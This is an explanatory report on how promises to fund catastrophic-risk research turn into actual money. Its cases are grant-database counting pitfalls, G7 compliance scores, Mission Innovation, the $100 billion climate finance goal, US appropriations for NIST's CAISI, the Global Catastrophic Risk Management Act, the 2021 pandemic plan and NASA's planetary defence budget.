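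*Living mapping review of global research funding for pandemic-prone infectious diseases* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues) counted 20,362 grants in the tracker in March 2025. The total grew by 38 per cent over the next nine months, but Pandemic PACT (2025) also added 19 pathogens to its scope in that time. Much of the increase probably came from this wider scope rather than new funding.

### What happens when software does the sorting

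Nobody runs an equivalent survey for extinction research. One alternative is to download a research council's full list of grants and use software to pick out the relevant ones, but this is unreliable when few grants cover the subject.

Suppose a list has 10,000 grants, of which 50 are relevant, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
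|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant grants | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other grants | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flagged grants, or 18 per cent, are relevant. If every grant is worth £500,000, the council spent £25 million on the subject, but the software's total is £122 million. These errors alone could make a government appear to have kept a promise to quadruple its funding. To reduce the wrong flags to five, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant grant in 2,000.

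A person can fix most of this by reading the 244 flagged grants, which is a few days' work. The five missed grants are harder to find. Someone who checked 500 of the unflagged grants at random would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none of them, and might wrongly conclude that the software had missed nothing.

Sorting grants still takes a lot of human work after software has filtered them, as Pandemic PACT shows. Software removed duplicates and obvious mismatches from about 324,000 records, leaving 62,578. People then reviewed those and rejected 34,402, or 55 per cent. Pathogens have distinctive names, but the terms used in research on extinction risk are more ambiguous. In a grant database, "extinction" may refer to the loss of beetle species, the dimming of starlight by dust or the fading of a learned fear in rats, and "alignment" often means comparing DNA sequences.

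A good language model that reads each abstract should make far fewer mistakes than a keyword search, and would make a survey of extinction research much cheaper than it was a few years ago. But it can't read what funders don't publish, and Pandemic PACT had no abstract for more than a fifth of its awards. A model also can't settle disagreements about definitions. If two experts disagree about whether a grant for reliable office software is research on loss of control, a model can apply either definition but can't determine which is right.

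### How researchers score governments on their promises

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, checks what governments do after summits of the seven large democracies and the European Union. Its researchers list every commitment in the leaders' texts, then choose about 20 that cover the main subjects. The group says it chose 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada. For each one, analysts decide what would count as keeping it and search for evidence of what each member did. This takes a lot of work, and the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) needed 816 pages to cover the 20 commitments chosen from the 2024 summit.

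Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of +0.38 therefore becomes 69 per cent. If every member did only part of what it promised, the group would score 50 per cent, which could be misread as half the members keeping their promises. A related team scores the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, on the same scale.

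G7 members score well on technology promises. The six digital commitments assessed from Kananaskis averaged 83 per cent compliance by late December 2025, and those from 2024 averaged 94 per cent, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*. But Scott reports in the same publication that leaders made 70 commitments on AI and other digital technology in 2025, more than two-thirds of them on AI. The researchers scored fewer than one in ten of the 70, so the 83 per cent average is weak evidence about the rest. A commitment on the health effects of wildfires scored 69 per cent at the same stage. The lowest score, 31 per cent, was for developing a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals.

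That last result may just mean that a roadmap takes longer than six months. It also fits a weakness in the method, which is that vague promises are easier to keep. If all eight members promised to "support research on AI safety" and each held a workshop, an analyst could reasonably give everyone +1, for a score of 100 per cent with hardly any money spent. If each instead promised £10 million in grants by the following March, five might pay in full, two might pay half and one might pay nothing. Their average would be (5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 8 = +0.5, or 75 per cent, which is lower than the score for the workshops even though researchers would receive £60 million.

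The analysts can reduce this problem by setting a demanding standard for vague commitments, but then the score depends on a standard that the governments never accepted. The method also gives large and small economies the same weight, and a member gets a full score for something it would have done without the summit. Compliance scores are useful for finding out what governments did about a list of promises, but they are a poor way to compare the promises and do not measure how much new money followed.

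### Mission Innovation's promise to double clean energy research

Twenty governments launched Mission Innovation at the Paris climate conference in November 2015. Each said it would "seek to double" its public spending on clean energy research over five years. Advocates of extinction research would like a similar promise for their field. The members, including governments that joined later, together started from about $15 billion a year, so doubling it meant reaching about $30 billion.

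Mission Innovation's members missed their target of doubling research spending. By the initiative's own count, they were spending nearly $6 billion a year more in 2020 than at the start, an increase of just under 40 per cent. If the pledge had not specified a baseline and a multiple, the organisers could have presented this substantial increase as complete success.

The total can still mislead. If the extra spending grew steadily to $5.8 billion a year over five years, it would add up to about $17 billion. This is more than the original $15 billion a year, so a careless press release could make a 40 per cent rise look like a doubling by comparing the five-year sum with a one-year baseline.

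Members also chose their own baselines and lists of technologies. The United States started from $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2016, and Britain from £200 million a year. Some members counted nuclear power or cleaner ways of burning fossil fuels, which critics of those technologies would leave out. The original promise covered "state-directed" research as well as government research, so a country with large state-owned energy companies could include those companies' research.

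Official statistics don't settle these arguments, because two reputable series measure different things. The OECD explains that the International Energy Agency's figures include state-owned companies and demonstration projects, such as a full-size prototype power plant. The Frascati figures for energy research are narrower, so if a government paid for one expensive prototype, its spending might appear to double in the agency's figures but barely change in the Frascati figures.

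It is also unclear how much of the increase the promise caused. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed deep cuts to clean energy research, but Congress voted for increases, which counted towards Mission Innovation's total. Members of Congress had their own reasons, including jobs at laboratories in their states, and would probably have voted much the same way without the promise made in Paris.

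### The $100 billion climate finance goal

In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut their emissions and cope with climate change. The money could come from public or private sources. By the OECD's count, they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and passed the goal two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022. Oxfam valued the support at between $21 billion and $24.5 billion in 2020, and at no more than $35 billion in 2022.

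Most of the gap between the OECD's and Oxfam's figures comes from how they counted loans. The OECD counted each loan at its full value, while Oxfam counted only the part that amounts to a gift. Governments and development banks provided $68.3 billion of the OECD's total for 2020, of which about 71 per cent was loans and only about a quarter was grants.

Suppose a lender provides $100 million at 2 per cent annual interest, with the principal due after 20 years. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the repayments are worth about $63 million today, so the lender has in effect given away about $37 million. The OECD's climate total would include the full $100 million, while Oxfam's would include at most $37 million. A loan of the same size at the full market rate would also add $100 million to the OECD's total but nothing to Oxfam's.

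The OECD's figure for 2020 also included $13.1 billion of private investment that public money helped attract, and $1.9 billion of export credits, which support a country's own exporters. Oxfam excluded both, and counted only part of the money for projects in which climate was one of several aims, such as a new road with better drainage.

Both counts are reasonable. The promise was to "mobilise" money from many sources, and the OECD measured roughly that. Oxfam measured how much help poorer countries received, which is probably what most people thought had been promised. Oxfam's approach is the better model for research funding, because a study of nuclear winter, unlike a solar farm, doesn't earn money that could repay a loan.

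The Copenhagen text also said the money would be "new and additional", but governments never agreed on what it should be additional to. Suppose a country gives $10 billion a year in aid and moves $2 billion of it from schools to solar power. Its climate finance rises by $2 billion, but its total aid doesn't change. All of the $2 billion is new if the baseline is last year's climate spending, but none of it is if the baseline is total aid. The $2 billion also counts towards both the climate goal and the 0.7 per cent aid target.

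The charity CARE counted climate finance as additional only if the donor had already met the aid target. By this strict test, about 7 per cent of the climate finance rich countries reported between 2011 and 2020 was additional. This dispute is separate from the one about loans, because Oxfam's lower totals still include money moved from other aid. Counting only new money would reduce those totals further.

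### How £100 million can become £6 million a year

Several of these choices can combine, as in this invented example. A government announces "£100 million for AI safety research" over five years, and the supporting documents list four items.

| Item in the package | Sum | New public money for research? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing university grants, moved into the new programme | £30 million | No, unless they would otherwise have ended |
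| Computing credits from a technology company | £25 million | No, though researchers may need them |
| Loans to safety start-ups | £15 million | Only the part that amounts to a gift |
| New government grants | £30 million | Yes |

If the loans are at market rates, the new public money is £30 million, or £6 million a year. If projects start late and researchers spend only 80 per cent of that, spending falls to £4.8 million a year. The £100 million figure is not dishonest, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the amount the government had added to its yearly spending on research.

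Computing credits may be exactly what a team needs, because AI experiments can be very expensive to run, and companies provide some credits as part of the British alignment package. But a company usually values its credits at the full retail price, which is more than they cost it to supply. Credits are also worth less than the same amount of cash to a team that would have chosen another supplier or hired another researcher. A funder can deal with this by listing credits separately from cash.

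The old grants are harder to judge. The £30 million is additional if the announcement saved a programme that the research council was about to close, even though spending stays flat. If the council would have renewed the grants anyway, only their name has changed. Outsiders can sometimes find the same projects in earlier lists, but they usually can't see what officials would have decided without the announcement, so it is often impossible to prove whether the money is additional.

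Suppose that £10 million of the new grants passes through an international fund, which announces it as part of its programme. Anyone who adds the two announcements will count that £10 million twice. Furst and colleagues face this problem with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which awarded $3.3 billion of the research funding in their database but gets its money from governments and charities. They credit the coalition with its awards and don't add what governments paid into it unless the records list them as co-funders. This avoids double counting in the world total, but it understates how much those governments contributed.

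The best protection against double counting is a public record of each payment, with the original funder, the recipient, the amount paid that year and one reference number that stays the same when the money is passed on. Many funders already publish part of this. In Pandemic PACT's database, 73 per cent of awards have a reference number from the funder and 63 per cent have an end date. When the reference number is missing, a checker has to compare titles and amounts and guess whether two entries are the same grant.

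## How does a commitment become money in the United States?

An American agency can spend money on research only after Congress has appropriated it. Presidents can propose programmes and other laws can require them, but neither provides the money. CAISI, which tests advanced AI systems for the government, has completed this process and gets about $11 million a year. A 2022 law on global catastrophic risk led to one report but no budget, and Congress never funded the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan of 2021. These results seem to depend more on support from the committees that write the spending bills than on whether a commitment names a sum or a responsible agency.

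### From the president's request to a payment

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. NIST sends its request to the department, the department sends one to the Office of Management and Budget, and the president then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. Work on several years' budgets overlaps. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 Congress was working on NIST's 2027 budget while officials prepared the request for 2028.

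The president's request is only a proposal. For 2026, the administration requested $67.4 billion for the spending bill that covers NIST, 18 per cent less than the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress provided $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

An authorisation is a law that permits or orders a programme, sets out its duties and may name a sum. Congress can then appropriate less than that sum, or nothing. It also pays for many programmes that have no authorisation of their own, including CAISI, which the Commerce Department created and Congress has not yet authorised.

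Congress provides the money through appropriations. Committees in the House and the Senate each write twelve spending bills a year, and the two chambers must then agree on a text for the president to sign. For 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST and the Senate Appropriations Committee about $1.6 billion. The final deal provided $1.85 billion and passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST's total rose by 60 per cent in a year, but $663 million of the total was for local projects chosen by members of Congress, and funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million.

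The law usually contains little detail. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill for 2027, would give NIST's research account a lump sum of $1 billion. The bill reserves $274.6 million of it for local projects, but its NIST paragraph has no sum for CAISI. Instructions that detailed normally go into a committee report or an explanatory statement, which the committees publish alongside the law. Such a statement is generally not binding unless the law incorporates it, but agencies nearly always follow it because the same committees will decide their budgets the next year.

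Each agency then sends the committees an operating plan, also called a spend plan, within 45 days of the law's enactment, and this becomes the baseline for judging later changes. For the health and education bill, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* counts any item with its own dollar figure in the law or the accompanying reports as a separate "program, project, and activity". Moving money between items is called reprogramming. For 2026 the committees told NIST and the agencies funded alongside it not to cut or reprogramme a listed item without their approval. Federal Budget IQ reports the same 45-day deadline for NIST, but in mid-June, five months after the votes, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's plan as under review within the executive branch.

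The Office of Management and Budget also controls when an agency can use its money, usually by releasing it in instalments. The agency can then make obligations, which are legally binding commitments such as signed contracts or grant awards. A university with a three-year grant has a claim on the money from the day of the award, but may not receive the last payment until years later. Obligations are therefore better evidence than appropriations that someone will do the research, though an appropriation is good evidence that Congress wanted it.

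### "No less than" and "up to"

The explanatory statement for 2026 includes "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. To comply, NIST has to spend at least $55 million on the work, but the "up to" wording doesn't require it to give CAISI any money.

Some outlets reported the whole $55 million as CAISI's, which is more than five times the correct figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that follows the subject closely, also made mistakes. In an April 2026 letter, ARI (2026) wrote that Congress had given NIST's AI work $55 million "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI, but the $10 million is a maximum, not a fixed sum. In a separate statement, ARI described the $55 million as "up to", although that figure is a minimum.

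Gates and Szakal, giving NIST's own figures, put CAISI's present budget at $11.0 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling, and don't explain the difference. CAISI may also be drawing on other NIST money. Either way, its funding has hardly grown, because the committees had already allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024.

### More for CAISI, less for the laboratories

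For 2027 the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut NIST's laboratory programmes by $115 million, or 14 per cent. The table uses the figures in Gates and Szakal's slides.

| NIST funding, $ million | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes, including AI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Local projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
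| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts CAISI's proposed total at $27 million instead of $28 million. The difference probably comes from how the increase is counted. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but only $16.1 million of that is new money for CAISI, and the other $0.9 million is an adjustment to the existing budget. Adding the full $17 million to CAISI's $11 million gives $28 million, while adding only the new money gives about $27 million.

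About $11 million of the increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, including their weaknesses and the threats they pose to national security. The other $5 million would fund research on frontier models, the publication of evaluations of them, and the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also fund 34 new positions in NIST's AI work. Gates and Szakal mention tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, which are relevant to global catastrophe. But they also describe CAISI's purpose as speeding up AI innovation and securing American dominance of the market. A strict count of catastrophe research would leave out the part of the $28 million that serves those aims, but the request doesn't show how large that part is.

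The money for AI would come alongside cuts elsewhere in NIST. Quantum research would lose $28 million, and work on biotechnology and biomanufacturing would lose $19 million, a third of its budget. NIST's biologists have helped to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a precaution against engineered pathogens. If the cut reached that work, the country might become less able to stop someone from ordering the DNA for a virus, even as it got better at testing whether an AI model can help design one.

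### What the House and Senate have proposed

Twenty-six advocacy groups, universities and companies signed ARI's letter in April 2026, asking the House appropriations committee to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but they didn't name a sum. In May the committee approved a bill that would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than even the president had requested, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed out. The committee majority's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists investment in AI among the bill's achievements. That could be consistent with the cut if the committee protected AI while reducing the laboratories' total funding.

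The same summary gives NIST's total as $1.3 billion, 29.6 per cent below 2026. About 70 per cent of the cut is to local projects rather than NIST's own work. Excluding those projects, NIST's funding would fall by 13 per cent.

Senate appropriators published their version on 12 November, as a draft for the committee to debate. It would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Their summary doesn't give separate amounts for local projects, the laboratories or CAISI, so the totals alone don't show which chamber would give the laboratories more. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* found that the Senate drafts keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The proposals differ most clearly on the National Science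 Foundation, which has $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027, the president asked for about $4 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate draft has $8.8 billion.

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The president had requested more than that for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He admitted that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the issue to endanger the bill.

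The committee voted to have CAISI develop standards for AI agents, include research on how models reach their results, and assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, which is close to the concern about losing control. But Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. As it left the committee, the bill would give CAISI more work without settling whether it would have the money or the people to do it.

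An authorisation of $100 million would not itself have funded CAISI, but it would have given appropriators a target and made the centre harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish. Obernolte is also working on a draft law that would combine CAISI's authorisation with limits on state AI laws. Those limits are far more controversial, so disagreement over them could affect the centre's legal status.

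### Stopgaps, cancelled money and withheld money

Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by 1 October. It usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level and generally bars them from starting new programmes. The one for early fiscal 2026 also limited early grants from programmes that normally award most of their grants at the start of the year, so that agencies wouldn't commit money before Congress set the final amount (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into these laws.

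The House passed the current resolution on 1 September 2026 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026), and it expires on 11 December. By the end of November Congress hadn't finished the annual bills, and Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, said he heard talk only of another stopgap until February or March. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House wanted exceptions, including for defence, missile defence and wildfires, but CAISI was not among the examples given.

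The leaders of the two chambers then disagreed about how to extend the funding. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Senate was preparing a package that would keep the government open into early 2027 and include a defence policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The next day House appropriators introduced one that would run until 19 March (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). On 9 December the chambers were still expected to go ahead with different plans (CBS News, 2026, *House and Senate push ahead with different plans to avoid government shutdown*). NIST's funding lapses at the end of 11 December unless one of the bills passes, in which case the decision on CAISI's increase will probably wait until 2027.

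CAISI loses time in a delay of this kind. By 19 March, 170 days into the fiscal year, it would have had about $5 million to spend at a rate of $11 million a year, compared with $13 million under the president's request. CAISI wouldn't necessarily lose the difference, because the House bill lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent. But it would be hard to hire 34 people based on a budget that Congress might not approve.

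Congress can also cancel money it has already appropriated by passing a law called a rescission. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, at President Trump's request. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who proposes a rescission can hold the money back for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must release it if Congress doesn't agree.

The 45-day limit does not protect appropriations that expire at the end of September, because a president who proposes in August to cancel them can hold the money until it expires. The administration did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the practice illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep most of the money frozen while a lawsuit continued. NIST's research money has no expiry date, so a president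 can't use this method to cancel it.

Officials can still delay NIST's money by holding a spending plan under review, releasing funds in small instalments or publishing grant competitions late. This year's Senate drafts have stricter rules on spending plans and notices to Congress, which the Stand Up for Science Foundation links to growing concern about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their money. A researcher whose grant arrives eleven months late may already have left for another job, even if the agency eventually obligates every dollar.

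### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the homeland security committee, wrote the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. That bill passes every year, so it is useful for passing measures that might never get a vote of their own, but it can't supply money.

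The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) a year to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, in consultation with more than a dozen other parts of government. It required them to repeat the assessment every ten years. They also had to write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, test it in an exercise and recommend further action to Congress. The Act specified no sum for this work, so the department had to find the money in its existing budget.

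Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it. The report, by Willis and colleagues, came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. For each, the team considered how likely the danger was, what harm it could do, how it might change over the next decade and how good the evidence was.

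Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably continue to grow, because of the four dangers driven by human activity. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes was not rising. They also found large gaps in the evidence, especially about AI, and recommended a larger and better coordinated programme of federally funded research. This recommendation was the closest the Act came to paying for research on extinction, but it had no budget attached and didn't oblige any agency to ask for one.

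Neither Homeland Security nor FEMA appears to have published the strategy for civilians or announced the exercise, though some of the planning may be going on out of public view. Congress doesn't appear to have created a budget line for the Act. Portman left the Senate days after the Act became law, and Peters is leaving in January 2027. The next assessment isn't due until the 2030s, so officials will have few occasions to notice that the rest of the work is missing.

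The Act was still worth passing. It put a definition of existential risk into American law and led the government to commission a serious comparison of the main dangers, which it might otherwise never have done. The Act could have achieved more by requiring more frequent assessments and making each agency include the recommended research in its next budget request. Appropriators would then have had a specific sum to consider, though Congress could still have refused to fund it.

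### The $65 billion pandemic plan

Unlike the Act, the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which the White House published in September 2021, gave specific figures. It would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. About $24 billion of this was for vaccines, $12 billion for treatments and $5 billion for diagnostic tests, and the rest was for areas such as early warning, protective equipment and laboratory safety. Its goals included having a tested vaccine within 100 days of scientists identifying a new threat, and enough doses for everyone in the United States within 130 days.

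The plan's cost works out at $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, enough to roughly double what American health agencies had for medical countermeasures in 2025. The plan compared the effort to the Apollo programme and proposed a single "mission control" in the health department to manage it.

The White House asked Congress to start with $15 billion to $20 billion, and hoped to get the money through a large social spending bill that needed only Democratic votes. The version the House passed that November included roughly $10 billion for pandemic preparedness and public health, much of it for ordinary health departments. The Senate never passed the bill, and the smaller one that Democrats passed in 2022 included no money for pandemic preparedness.

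President Biden tried again in his 2023 budget, requesting $81.7 billion over five years for the health agencies. He lowered the request to $20 billion in the 2024 and 2025 budgets. All three requests were for mandatory money, which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills, and Congress approved none of them. It did create a White House office for pandemic policy in December 2022 and raise some regular budgets, including BARDA's main development budget, which went from $745 million to $950 million for 2023. The administration also moved $5 billion of leftover Covid-19 money into better vaccines and treatments for coronaviruses.

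The plan may have helped agencies argue for those increases, but Congress provided no dedicated funding for it, despite a detailed estimate and an obvious need. The pandemic had started a year and a half earlier and had killed more than 600,000 Americans.

### Which feature made the difference?

| | CAISI | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 2021 pandemic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | NIST | Homeland Security and FEMA | Health department, with a proposed central office |
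| Named sum | Up to $10 million for 2026 | None | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years |
| Main backers | Appropriators, and later the president | Two senators on the homeland security committee | The White House |
| Result | About $11 million a year | One assessment, from existing money | No dedicated money |

All three commitments in the table had a responsible agency, so having one doesn't explain their different outcomes. It does help explain why the Act produced a report, since two named officials would have broken the law by doing nothing. The pandemic plan had by far the most detailed figures and Congress still turned it down, so naming a sum doesn't explain the differences either. Congress had also once ordered NASA to look for asteroids without paying for most of the search.

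Support from appropriators is the explanation that fits best, but it may be circular, because the main evidence that appropriators supported CAISI is that they funded it. A supporter on the committee isn't enough, since Peters joined the Senate appropriations committee in 2023 and the Act still got no budget line.

BARDA is a better comparison because it also works on pandemics and would have carried out a good part of the pandemic plan. Its regular budget goes through the appropriations committees every year, and for 2026 they gave it more than the president requested. Most of the plan's money would have gone to the same agencies for the same kind of work, but the White House sought it in special bills that bypassed those committees. So neither the choice of agency nor indifference to pandemics can explain the difference.

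The size of the request might help explain which commitments get funded. Appropriators can find $10 million for CAISI in a billion-dollar research account without taking much from other programs, while $65 billion would have competed with child care and climate policy. BARDA's $2.2 billion for 2026 shows that Congress will fund larger sums, but it built that budget up over nearly two decades. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a small request from the effect of friendly appropriators, and the two probably occur together.

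CAISI's 2027 budget will be a useful test of how much the appropriators matter. The president wants $28 million for CAISI and members of the science committee want to authorise more than $20 million, so the proposal has an agency, a sum and influential backers outside the appropriations committees. If the final explanatory statement still allows CAISI only "up to $10 million", that will greatly strengthen the case that the appropriators are important. For anyone trying to fund this kind of research, "no less than $20 million" in that statement would be more useful than an authorisation of $100 million.

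## How did the search for dangerous asteroids get a regular budget?

NASA spent less than $4 million looking for dangerous asteroids in 2009. In 2024 it spent almost $300 million on planetary defence, its name for finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. This is probably the clearest case of research on an extinction-level risk getting routine public funding. Congress had ordered a large survey in 2005, but the money came only after asteroids became useful to NASA's astronaut programme and to a laboratory in Maryland. By then astronomers had found most of the asteroids big enough to threaten the whole world.

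### Two surveys, and little money for either

In 1990 Congress told NASA to study how to find asteroids that might hit Earth. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and a House bill called for a survey of objects wider than one kilometre, roughly the size at which an impact would cause worldwide harm. NASA began this survey, Spaceguard, in 1998 with a budget of $3 million to $5 million a year. The goal was to find 90 per cent of the objects within ten years. The budget was enough because large asteroids are fairly bright, so astronomers could use ordinary telescopes. They reached 90 per cent around 2010, about two years late.

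The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act became law on 30 December 2005 and lowered the minimum size of the objects in the search to 140 metres. It requires NASA to run a survey, with the goal of finding 90 per cent of these objects within 15 years (text on GovInfo). The Act also added warning of asteroid impacts to NASA's official purposes.

Congress provided no money for the survey, but it did ask NASA to recommend a method and propose a budget, according to a SpaceNews report on the survey. NASA replied in 2007 that it couldn't afford to start a new programme. In January 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the administration had not requested the money to complete the survey and Congress had not appropriated it (Clark (2010), in *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*). The search was costing less than staff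 at NASA headquarters spent on travel (Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*).

### The budget year by year

Dreier, who works for The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, separates funding for ground-based searches and research from funding for DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid. Later figures come from NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, and from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). These figures allow a similar split between research and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building to find asteroids.

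| Fiscal year | Total, $ million | Searches and research | Flight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2007 | 3 to 5 a year | 3 to 5 a year | 0 |
| 2008 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 2011 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 6.4 (DART) |
| 2017 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 16.1 (DART) |
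| 2018 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 (DART) |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 59.0 | 98.0 (DART) |
| 2020 to 2022, as planned in 2019 | 150 to 160 a year | – | – |
| 2023 | 135.5 | 45.5 | 90.0 (NEO Surveyor) |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 41.0 | 255.7 (NEO Surveyor) |
| 2025 | – | 41 | – |
| 2026 request | 304.2 | 37.9 | 266.3 (NEO Surveyor) |
| 2027, as planned in 2025 | 346.3 | 40.8 | 305.5 (NEO Surveyor) |
| 2027 House bill | – | – | At least 283.7 (NEO Surveyor) |
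| 2028, as planned in 2025 | 81.0 | 43.9 | 37.1 (NEO Surveyor) |

Searches and research cost $40.5 million in 2014 and $41.0 million in 2024, a fall of about a quarter after inflation. The total rose by $256 million between those years, nearly all of it for NEO Surveyor, a telescope that will search for asteroids. NASA is therefore spending more on finding them, but the people who run ground telescopes, calculate orbits and study how to deflect an asteroid have had almost no lasting increase in funding in a decade. One observatory told the auditors that it needed to replace two old cameras.

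The regular part of the budget is therefore about $40 million a year, and the rest depends on which spacecraft NASA is building. The auditors warned that, under current projections, NASA might launch no planetary defence mission after NEO Surveyor, which is why the total falls sharply in 2028.

### What moved the money

The scientific case for the search was the same in 2010 as in 2005, so Dreier looks for a political explanation. In its 2011 budget, the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed other destinations, including asteroids. It also requested $20.8 million for asteroid searches, up from $3.8 million the year before, and justified this partly by saying that explorers might visit asteroids. Funding reached that level in 2012. It doubled in 2014, when NASA proposed to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit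 and first had to find a suitable one.

The National Research Council's report probably helped with the first increase, because it explained what larger budgets would achieve and NASA cited it. Dreier mentions no such report for the second increase, so the astronaut programme seems the better explanation. In 2017 NASA dropped the plan to tow an asteroid, but the searches kept most of their funding.

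According to Dreier, the White House had already settled its request for $40 million when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The asteroid was 18 metres wide and exploded about 23 kilometres above the city, and more than 1,000 people were hurt. People often credit this explosion for the budget, and it may have made it easier for Congress to approve the full amount. But Congress had also approved almost exactly what the president requested in the two previous years.

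In a critical 2014 audit, NASA's inspector general found one official managing a loose collection of asteroid projects and recommended a formal programme. NASA officials used this to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office brought in little money, since most of that year's increase went to DART, a mission to test asteroid deflection. An accounting change in 2018 probably mattered more, because it gave planetary defence its own budget line within planetary science, alongside programmes such as Mars exploration, and made room for a series of missions.

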